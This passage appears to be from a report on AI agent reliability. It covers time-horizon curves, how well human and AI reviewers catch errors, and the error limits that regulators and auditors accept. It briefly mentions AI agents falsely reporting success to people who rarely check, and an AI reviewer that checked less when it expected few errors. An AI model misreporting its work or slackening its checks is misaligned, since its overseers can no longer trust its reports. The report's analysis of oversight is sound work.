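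The length of the lists in the prompt explained most of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. This is surprising because the longer lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to Qwen3-8B's prompt. It is unclear whether the model had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or made mistakes because its reasoning also became longer.

The hazard rate also rose within runs for at least some of the chains. If it had not, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual chance was on average about 50 percentage points lower than that square. This comparison uses two points in the same run, so it does not depend on the assumption that failed.

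These are two small models on an artificial task, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for an agent doing office work. The result is still a reason for caution about METR's curve. If agents fail more often at long tasks, the curve does not show whether they get worse as they work or whether the tasks are harder from the start.

When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting long work can therefore help, but someone or something has to check the value at each handover.

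### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

A company that hands over routine work usually needs far more than a 50% success rate. The Weibull formula can be rearranged to give the length of task that an agent completes with any probability p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × (ln p ÷ ln 0.5)^(1 ÷ κ)

For p = 0.99, the ratio of logarithms is 0.0145. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has a 99% horizon of 600 minutes × 0.0145, or about 9 minutes. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the ratio is raised to the power of 1 ÷ 0.6, which gives 0.00086 and a 99% horizon of about 31 seconds. METR's own type of curve gives a third result.

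| Curve, all with a 50% horizon of 10 hours | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.2 hours | 91 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 74 minutes | 5 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, β = 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 38 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 31 seconds |

The highest 80% horizon is about twice the lowest, and the highest 99% horizon is 17 times the lowest. These figures depend only on how average success changes with task length, so they are the same whether the hazard rate within each task rises or falls.

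METR has too few tasks to determine which of the 99% figures is right. On 9-minute tasks, a constant hazard rate predicts 99% success and the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 predicts 95%. Telling these apart requires many tasks of about that length. An agent would have to complete at least 299 independent tasks without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate was below 1%. METR has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

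Faulty scoring programs would also affect 99% horizons, and METR cites sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it doesn't publish them. Errors on very easy tasks already strongly influence its fitted curves and tend to make them too shallow.

The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found makes the problem worse. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, an agent's success rate is almost the same on both, so a very small change in that rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of the region to the other. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, most of the estimates in the table fall within that region or at its edge.

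METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If that is right, the difference between 31 seconds and 9 minutes is about four doublings, or 15 months at the current rate. But the similarity between the two trends is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR's curve has too few parameters to estimate the two horizons separately, as METR (2026) pointed out in January. Better results on tasks that an agent rarely completes can even lower its 80% horizon.

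A 99% horizon is also an average over many tasks. Agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task, so an agent with a 99% horizon of a few minutes may still complete a particular two-hour task almost every time. A company that gives agents the same type of work every week would learn more from testing them repeatedly on that work than from any of these curves.

### How human failures affect the measure

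The professionals whose completion times METR uses to measure task length also failed at some of the tasks. METR excludes their failed attempts, which probably makes tasks look shorter than they are. If four people attempt a task and only two succeed, each in two hours, METR records a length of two hours, although a typical person would need longer or might never finish.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included. They rose by between 28% and 47%, so a horizon of 10 hours would become about 13 to 15 hours. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

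The growth trend was more robust. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. However, METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

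*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with people directly, defining the horizon as the longest task at which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If that trend continued, AI would match human reliability on tasks of all lengths in about 2026 or 2027, though with substantial uncertainty.

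Comparing agents with people who also fail is fairer than comparing them with a fixed 50% success rate, but most of the faster growth could come from the geometry of the curves. Human success declines slowly with task length, so the human and AI curves cross at a shallow angle, and a small rise in the AI curve moves the crossing point a long way. With Hamilton's shapes of 0.37 for people and 0.6 for an AI model, doubling the model's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by about six. If the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing point would then double every 2.6 months, without any AI progress beyond what the 50% horizon already shows. Similarly, if the 50% horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the crossing point is wrong by a factor of about six.

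The human curve also shows that extending such curves to 99% is unreliable. A person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a shape of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of about 0.4 seconds. Yet people typing data from a form get more than 99% of fields right, and each field takes longer than that to type. METR's testers were doing unfamiliar technical work as fast as they could, so their failures on long tasks reveal little about how accurate people are at short, practised ones. AI agents' failures on long tasks may also reveal little about their accuracy on short, practised ones.

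## How many errors review catches

The AI error rates given so far are mostly for unchecked work. How much review lowers them depends on its catch rate, the share of errors it finds. The THERP handbook assumes that a checker with a checklist catches about 90% of errors, but checkers caught between 44% and 63% in experiments in a factory, a drug-safety simulation and an assessment of teaching. In everyday work, people often skip part of the check.

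### Checkers in the handbooks

Swain and Guttmann estimate the probability that a checker in a nuclear plant misses an error in someone else's work.

| Type of check | Probability of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check in which the checker takes a measurement | 0.01 |
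| Check by someone who is also reading out the instructions | 0.5 |
| Second routine check of the same work | 0.5 |

The Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so it extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from experience in weapons production. The inspectors had found between 30% and 90% of defects. They found fewer defects when at most 1% of items were defective, when they looked at the product without handling it, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. An employee who reads through an agent's mostly correct report, looking for any kind of mistake, works under all three conditions.

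The estimates also assume that inspectors carry out the check as intended. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly to turn a part and then watch the assembler do it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the value, read the meter and announced when to stop, while the assembler looked at the inspector. Only one person was reading the meter, so nobody was checking the work. An analyst who assumed the usual 90% catch rate would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

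In the handbook, supervisors are much worse than checkers at catching errors. Swain and Guttmann estimate that when an operator does not carry out a spoken instruction, there is a 0.90 chance that the supervisor wrongly believes it was done. Operators follow such instructions so reliably that supervisors seldom check. Someone who delegates a task to a usually reliable AI agent is in a similar position when the agent falsely reports success.

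Swain and Guttmann know of no case in which a check made workers so careless that it brought no benefit. Some people object that workers take less care when they know someone will check their work, but if the checker misses 10% of errors, the worker would have to make ten times as many mistakes for the result to be no better than unchecked work.

### Dependence between checkers

A second checker adds less than the first if both tend to miss the same errors. THERP has five levels of this dependence. If *k* is the probability that a checker misses an error when working independently, the probability that the second checker misses an error that the first has already missed is:

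*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The table shows the result for two checkers who each miss 10% of errors.

| Dependence | *a* | THERP's equation | Second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
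| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence between successive checkers of routine work, because later checkers do not expect to find errors. Under that assumption, a second checker reduces the share of missed errors from 10% to 5.5%, compared with 1% if the checkers were independent. Swain and Guttmann give no credit for a third checker. SPAR-H uses the same equations. Kelly and Boring explain that it requires at least moderate dependence for the third error in a series and at least high dependence for the fourth, so an analyst cannot reach a very low error probability just by adding checkers.

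Changing the method of checking can lower the dependence between the check and the original work. In Swain and Guttmann's example, someone checking the arithmetic on a tax return is likely to repeat the original mistake if they add each column from the top again, but less likely to if they add it from the bottom.

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the values of *a* had no documented basis. The NRC has issued newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), but Yang and Park report that the field still relies on the old equations. They estimated *a* from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two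 trials in which both actions failed, and the same person performed both actions, so the results provide little evidence about separate checkers.

An experiment that Swain and Guttmann describe comes closer. Inspectors from an electronics plant found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about another 15% of the total in each of the next two. The first inspection therefore missed 55% of the defects, and the second missed about 73% of those, leaving 40% of the total. If the second inspection would have found 45% by itself, *a* is about 0.39, between moderate and high dependence. After the sixth inspection, the inspectors found essentially nothing more, although defects may have remained.

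### Spreadsheets, data entry and medicines

How many errors a spreadsheet audit catches depends heavily on the method of inspection. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports that field audits overall found errors in 24% of spreadsheets, while the most recent and generally better audits found them in at least 86%. If the spreadsheets in all the audits were equally likely to contain errors, the audits as a whole missed the errors in more than 70% of the faulty spreadsheets.

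*An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four clinical trials, cites evidence that double entry, in which all the data are typed a second time, is far superior to checking the data visually or reading them aloud. The advantage holds whether two people type the data or one person types them twice. Double entry probably works better because a person who retypes a value has to read it again, while a person who compares two values may see what they expect to see.

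Double entry does not catch every error. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports an error rate of 0% after correction, meaning that no differences remained between the two typed versions. Software that compares the versions cannot flag a value that both typists got wrong in the same way. The pooled error rates for single and double entry suggest that the second entry removes only about half of the errors.

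Other kinds of supervision may achieve nothing. Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008), in *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact on data*, studied the entry of 6,446 medical charts in four phases and found that checks on the data manager had no effect on the reliability of the data.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, but the evidence that this works is weak. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison with 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The second check prevented 29% of errors, or about one for every 1,160 medicines given. The researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. Both rates are far below the 5.5% or more that observers usually record, so the study probably missed most errors or defined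 them more narrowly.

A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies it covered did not establish whether the nurses checked independently. Little benefit in a study may therefore mean that the second check does not work or that it seldom took place.

A simulation suggests that people often miss errors because they skip checks. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, healthcare staff prepared a drug in a setting with planted errors. Of the participants, 55% noticed a documented allergy, 55% the wrong drug strength or form, 60% a mismatch between the patient's wristband and record, and 63% an expired drug. They completed a median of one of the seven items in a required double-check. The most common item was the dose, which 48% checked.

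*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* attributes skipped checks to interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. It also distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse merely confirms the first nurse's conclusion. The inspector who asked the assembler for the correct value was doing a primed check. An employee who reads an agent's conclusion before looking at the evidence is also doing a primed check.

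### People reviewing AI output

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts catch errors in AI judgements. EduPanel is a system of three AI agents that rates videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each one. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings.

Plausible errors were harder to catch. The experts caught 29% of errors when the planted rating was two points off, 41% when three points off and 55% when four points off. This matters for AI work because its errors are often plausible.

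These rates also show why review is frustrating when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 AI ratings are wrong. At the rates in the experiment, experts would object to 22 of the 50 wrong ratings and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so fewer than one in five objections would be justified. If half the ratings were wrong, about four in five objections would be justified. A reviewer whose suspicions usually prove unfounded may reasonably start to ignore them.

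Reviewers may notice an error without correcting it. The experts in the EduPanel study rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI. If reviewers find 44% of errors but correct only half of those, 78% of the original errors remain, compared with 56% if they correct every error they find.

In software, much AI-written work gets no human review. Developers normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on before it becomes part of the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that the reviewers of the rest were mostly AI agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review.

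Projects run by AI developers and other large organisations review more of their code changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 such organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific users of AI may therefore account for most of the gap.

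### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on review at scale. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the target ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

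The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers probably caught a smaller share of errors than before. If they were as careful as before, and caught as many errors when they approved without commenting as when they commented, their catch rate fell by about a quarter, as did the share of pull requests they reviewed. If they caught nothing when they approved without commenting, the rate fell by almost half.

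This change seems to reflect the volume of work more than excessive trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. After the target was set, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of review, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

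Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem. Suppose that 10% of pull requests arrive with a defect, reviewers catch half of these, and the team later reverts one in five of the rest. The team then reverts 1% of all pull requests. If the catch rate fell from 50% to 25% and nothing else changed, it would revert 1.5%. The steady share of reverts is therefore evidence against a sudden increase in serious, visible defects.

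The revert rate is much weaker evidence about missed errors in general. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Undiscovered security flaws and code that works but is hard to maintain do not lead to reverts. Rapid growth also lowers the rate, because reverts of older work are divided by a larger number of new pull requests. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but total output per developer rose faster.

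Bug fixes may indicate errors that reverts do not show. A study by He and colleagues found that by April 2026, AI use had raised the number of bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times its previous level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This comparison misses later fixes and fixes by other developers.

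The results also do not show that human review is unnecessary. Automated review may have caught the defects that people used to catch, the AI may have introduced fewer defects per change, or human reviewers may never have caught many. To distinguish between these explanations, the company would have to plant known defects in some pull requests and count how many each kind of review found.

### AI reviewing AI

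Researchers have planted errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers. Paul Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports catch rates of up to 82% in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine-learning papers. Two open models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

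AI reviewers also do worse on subtle errors. In the same study, three of the stronger systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, including 67% of those in formulas and 56% of those in text. When the checker examined 60 published papers, people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged, or 83%. If it also finds 60% of real mistakes, those papers contained about 440 mistakes.

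The catch rate also depends on whether the reviewer consults the sources. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI-written drafts with planted defects and limited how many lines it could look up in the source documents. The model caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The defects were evidently too plausible to spot from the draft alone.

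The reviewer also checked less when it expected few errors. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were defective (the true figure was 30%), it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups than when it knew the true rate. An accurate warning about the error rate can therefore make an AI reviewer more thorough. The experiment does not show whether people respond the same way, but they might, since the handbook attributes missed errors to checkers not expecting them.

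A model reviewing another model's work may miss errors that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

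Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Using one to check the other would have exposed almost none of those errors.

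Suppose a second model answers the same four-option questions as the agent, and a program flags every disagreement. The program misses an error only if both models choose the same wrong answer.

| Second model's error rate on questions the agent got wrong | Chance that two wrong answers match | Errors that escape | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 7% | 93% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 70% |

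The first row assumes that the two models' errors are independent. The second uses the agreement rate that Kim and colleagues measured. The third also assumes that the second model gets 20% of questions wrong overall but a higher share of those the agent got wrong, as it would if both models struggle with the same questions. This shared difficulty reduces the number of errors caught more than agreement on wrong answers does. The 60% figure does not measure it, because that figure covers only questions that both models got wrong.

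Shared errors also distort measurements of AI accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

Different models still catch more errors together than any one of them does alone. In Litvak's test, all the systems combined found 93 of the 100 errors, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed. The models are newer than those in Kim and colleagues' study, but the tasks are also different, so the results do not show that models' errors have become less correlated. Litvak did not count false alarms, and the combined results would include those from every system.

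All seven errors that every system missed were ones where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reviewer can check a wrong number against its source, but has to know what should be in a document to notice that something is missing.

### Tests, reconciliations and proofs

Some checks need no judgement once someone has set them up. A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as the invoices in a payment system and the supplier's statement. A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every input the proof covers, and a computer can check each step of the proof.

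These checks work equally well however long they run and however rare errors are. They can catch close to 100% of the errors they cover, but no others.

| Check | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software test | A wrong total for one of the tested invoices | A wrong total for an untested type of invoice |
| Reconciliation | An invoice missing from the payment system | An invoice charged to the wrong department |
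| Formal proof | Any input that makes the program break its specification | A specification that leaves out something the user needs |

A reconciliation is particularly useful for catching omissions, because the second record lists what should be there. It works only if the two records come from separate sources. If an agent misreads an invoice and writes the same wrong figure in both, the records will match. The same problem arises when an agent writes both a program and its tests, because it may misunderstand the request the same way both times.

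A check can also pass work that is plainly wrong. AppWorld's check passed an agent's work even though the agent had paid a coworker twice. Someone reading the list of payments could have noticed the duplicate.

Improving a check does not help with errors outside its scope. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, using assumed catch rates. If AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions would meet their target for payment errors. If it flagged all of them, 21 would. Keeping the 60% rate and adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases would help more, raising the number to 25, because people can find types of error that the AI cannot detect. With both improvements, 27 would meet their target.

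The same reasoning applies to a company where one person checks an agent's invoices. Suppose 100 invoices in a batch are wrong, 40 in the amount and 60 in some other detail, and the reviewer catches half of each kind, leaving 50 errors. A second reviewer with the same catch rate and high dependence on the first would find about 12 of them, while a reconciliation with the supplier's statement that catches every wrong amount would find 20.

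## Error rates that organisations accept

Review rarely removes every error, so an organisation has to decide how many of the remaining errors to accept. Regulators, auditors and buyers have set written limits for decades. These range from one failure in a billion flight hours for some aircraft systems to one deviation in ten transactions for some audits. Most evidence about what people accept from AI agents comes from surveys.

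### Acceptance sampling in manufacturing

A buyer who receives a lot of 1,000 items can inspect a sample and accept or reject the whole lot based on the result. The buyer and the producer first agree on an acceptable quality limit (AQL), which the standards body ASTM (2009) defines as the "worst tolerable process average" over a continuing series of lots. They then choose a sampling plan, which sets how many items to inspect and how many of those may be defective. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the producer wants lots that meet the AQL to pass almost every time, while the buyer wants much worse lots to pass very rarely.

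Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) test medical gloves by filling each one with a litre of water and looking for leaks, once immediately and again after two minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets an acceptable quality level (AQL) of 1.5% for surgeons' gloves and 2.5% for patient examination gloves. From a lot of 501 to 1,200 gloves, the inspectors test 80. They accept the lot if no more than 3 are defective for surgeons' gloves, or no more than 5 for examination gloves.

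If a share *p* of the gloves is defective, the chance of finding exactly *k* defective gloves in a sample of *n* is:

[*n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Adding up these chances from zero to the highest number allowed gives the chance that the lot passes.

| True share of defective gloves | Chance that a lot of surgeons' gloves passes | Chance that a lot of examination gloves passes |
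|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 3% | 78% | 97% |
| 5% | 43% | 79% |
| 8% | 11% | 38% |

Under an AQL of 1.5%, a lot in which 3% of the gloves are defective therefore still passes about four times in five. The buyer's protection comes mainly from rules that apply across many lots. Under the US Department of Defense's long-standing standard, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), inspection becomes stricter once two lots have failed within five consecutive lots. If five lots then fail under the stricter rules, inspection stops until the supplier has corrected the problem. The standard also states that an AQL gives a supplier no right to deliver any defective item.

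Buyers can set different AQLs depending on how serious a defect is. The Department of Defense classes defects as critical, major or minor. Critical defects make a product dangerous or stop a major item, such as an aircraft, from doing its job. Limits also change over time. The FDA originally allowed 2.5% for surgeons' gloves and 4.0% for examination gloves, but tightened both limits in December 2008.

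The Department of Defense says its sampling plans can cover data, records and administrative procedures, so a company could treat 1,000 invoices processed by an AI agent as a lot and check 80 of them. A clerk who typed as accurately as research staff would get up to about 2.9% of ten-field invoices wrong. At a 2.9% error rate, the clerk's work would pass the sampling plan for surgeons' gloves about 80% of the time.

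Sampling is much less useful for work that must be almost perfect. Even if all 80 sampled invoices were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The Department of Defense warns that its sampling plans do not suit products with only a few defects per million.

### Tolerable deviations in an audit

Auditors use samples to decide whether they can rely on a company's internal controls. If a manager has to approve every large invoice before the company pays it, each large invoice paid without approval is a deviation. The tolerable deviation rate is the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, suggests in its sampling standard that 5% or less might be reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the control and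 has no other test of it. When the auditor relies on it less, or has other evidence that it works, 10% or more might be reasonable.

An auditor who checks 59 payments and finds no deviations can be 95% confident that the true deviation rate is below 5%, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048. Two deviations in 60 payments would not support that conclusion, even though the observed rate would be only 3.3%, because a control with a true deviation rate of 5% would produce two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time.

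The glove inspector, by contrast, accepts a lot with 3 defective gloves in a sample of 80, or 3.75%, even though the limit is 1.5%. The inspector accepts a lot unless there is strong evidence that it is bad, whereas the auditor needs strong evidence that a control is good before relying on it. A company that tests an AI agent has to choose between these two approaches, and the choice can matter as much as the limit.

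A limit of 5% or 10% is less lax than it may seem for financial records, because a payment without an approval may still be for the right amount, and auditors also test the amounts directly.

### Payment errors in SNAP

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, has an error limit in law and publishes how far each state is from meeting it. Its basic measure is:

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

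The SNAP payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, a guide from an association of state and local human services agencies, notes that the rate counts dollars instead of cases, so a few large errors can outweigh many correct small payments. Reviewers leave out small errors. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) sets the threshold at $57 for fiscal 2025 and $58 for fiscal 2026, so a $50 monthly overpayment would not count towards the error rate.

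The federal government has so far paid the full cost of benefits. Under U.S. Congress' *Food and Nutrition Act of 2008* (2025), as amended in July 2025, states with high error rates must pay a share from fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
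| 10% or more | 15% |

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments. Only nine states were below the lowest threshold of 6%, according to *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. South Dakota had the lowest rate, at about 2.5%, and Alaska the highest, at more than 23%.

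A small change in the error rate near a threshold can have a large financial effect. ABC News gives the example of Missouri, which pays out about $1.5 billion in benefits a year and had an error rate of 8.7%. At that rate, the state would owe 10% of that amount, or $150 million. If it lowered its error rate to 7.9%, its wrong payments would fall by about $12 million and its bill by $75 million.

The law also gives the least accurate states more time. A state whose error rate for fiscal 2025 was at least 13.34% does not have to pay a share until fiscal 2029 at the earliest. A state with a rate of 13.2% in both 2025 and 2026 would have to pay a 15% share in fiscal 2028.

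An older penalty compares each state with the others. Under eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, part of the online code of federal regulations, a state becomes liable if its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. The amount is:

liability = benefits paid × (state's error rate − 6%) × 10%

With a national rate of 10.62%, the limit is about 11.2%. A state that paid $1.5 billion in benefits with an error rate of 12% would owe $9 million. Its share of benefit costs under the new law would be $225 million.

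Both penalties depend on error rates estimated from samples. State reviewers check a sample of cases, and federal reviewers recheck some of them and adjust the state's figure for any differences. If a state reviews too few of the cases in its sample, its rate goes up. The older penalty applies only when there is a 95% statistical probability that the state exceeded the limit. The cost-sharing thresholds make no allowance for chance, so Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, expect states' bills to vary considerably from year to year by chance alone. Suppose a state's true error rate is 7.5% and its estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The measured rate would be 8% or more in about 31% of years, and in those years the state's share of costs would double from 5% to 10%.

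State governors and eight other organisations have asked Congress to delay the penalties tied to the new limit, in the National Governors Association's *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026), dated December 3.

### Medical laboratories and aircraft systems

Laboratory measurements are almost never exactly right, so regulators have to decide how large an error to accept. Under CLIA, the US federal rules for clinical laboratories, laboratories regularly receive test samples without knowing the correct values. Since 2025, a glucose result has counted as correct if it is within 8% of the target, or within 6 milligrams per decilitre if that range is wider. In each round, a laboratory must get at least four of five samples right for most tests, but all five for blood groups, because a transfusion of the wrong type can kill the patient.

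A laboratory that gets 5% of samples wrong, with independent errors, would meet a rule requiring at least four out of five correct in about 98% of rounds, but would meet the stricter rule requiring all five in only about 77%.

Aircraft systems have far lower limits. For large airliners, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its effect:

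| Effect of the failure | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The FAA also requires that no single failure can be catastrophic, whatever its probability.

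Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion from past accident rates. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million hours for all systems combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them. A company could set limits for an agent's steps in the same way, by starting with the share of whole tasks it will allow to fail and dividing that among the steps.

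No manufacturer can confirm such a rate by testing, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of components, and the result is far too low if components that should fail independently can fail from the same cause. The limits apply to equipment, and manufacturers do not have to show that pilots meet them. Boring and Gertman put even exceptionally good human performance at no better than one error in 100,000 opportunities.

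### Harm and later correction

| Work | Unit | Limit | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving payments | Transaction | 5% or 10% deviations | Auditors also test the amounts |
| SNAP benefits | Dollar paid | Below 6% to avoid sharing costs | State and federal reviewers check samples |
| Examination gloves | Glove | AQL of 2.5% | FDA tests samples from lots |
| Surgeons' gloves | Glove | AQL of 1.5% | FDA tests samples from lots |
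| Glucose tests | Test sample | 1 in 5 outside the allowed range | Further rounds of testing |
| Blood groups | Test sample | 0 in 5 | Further rounds of testing |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | Flight hour | About 1 in a billion | No single failure may be enough |

The limits are in units too different to rank precisely across fields, but within each field they are stricter where the possible harm is greater. The accepted defect rate is lower for surgeons' gloves than for examination gloves, and the accepted probability of a catastrophic failure is lower than that of a major one. Limits are looser when someone is likely to catch the problem later. Auditors can accept 10% instead of 5% when they have other evidence, and a benefits office can correct the next month's payment.

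The error rates that organisations accept depend on more than the harm errors cause. The older SNAP penalty depends on other states' error rates, so the same error rate can be acceptable one year and not the next. The aviation limit partly reflects past accident rates and a convenient guess that there are 100 failure conditions.

A written limit is also a poor guide to actual performance. SNAP's national error rate is well above 6%, and the programme continues to operate. An employer who requires an AI agent to meet a written standard should therefore check whether the current staff meet it.

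### Surveys of acceptable AI error

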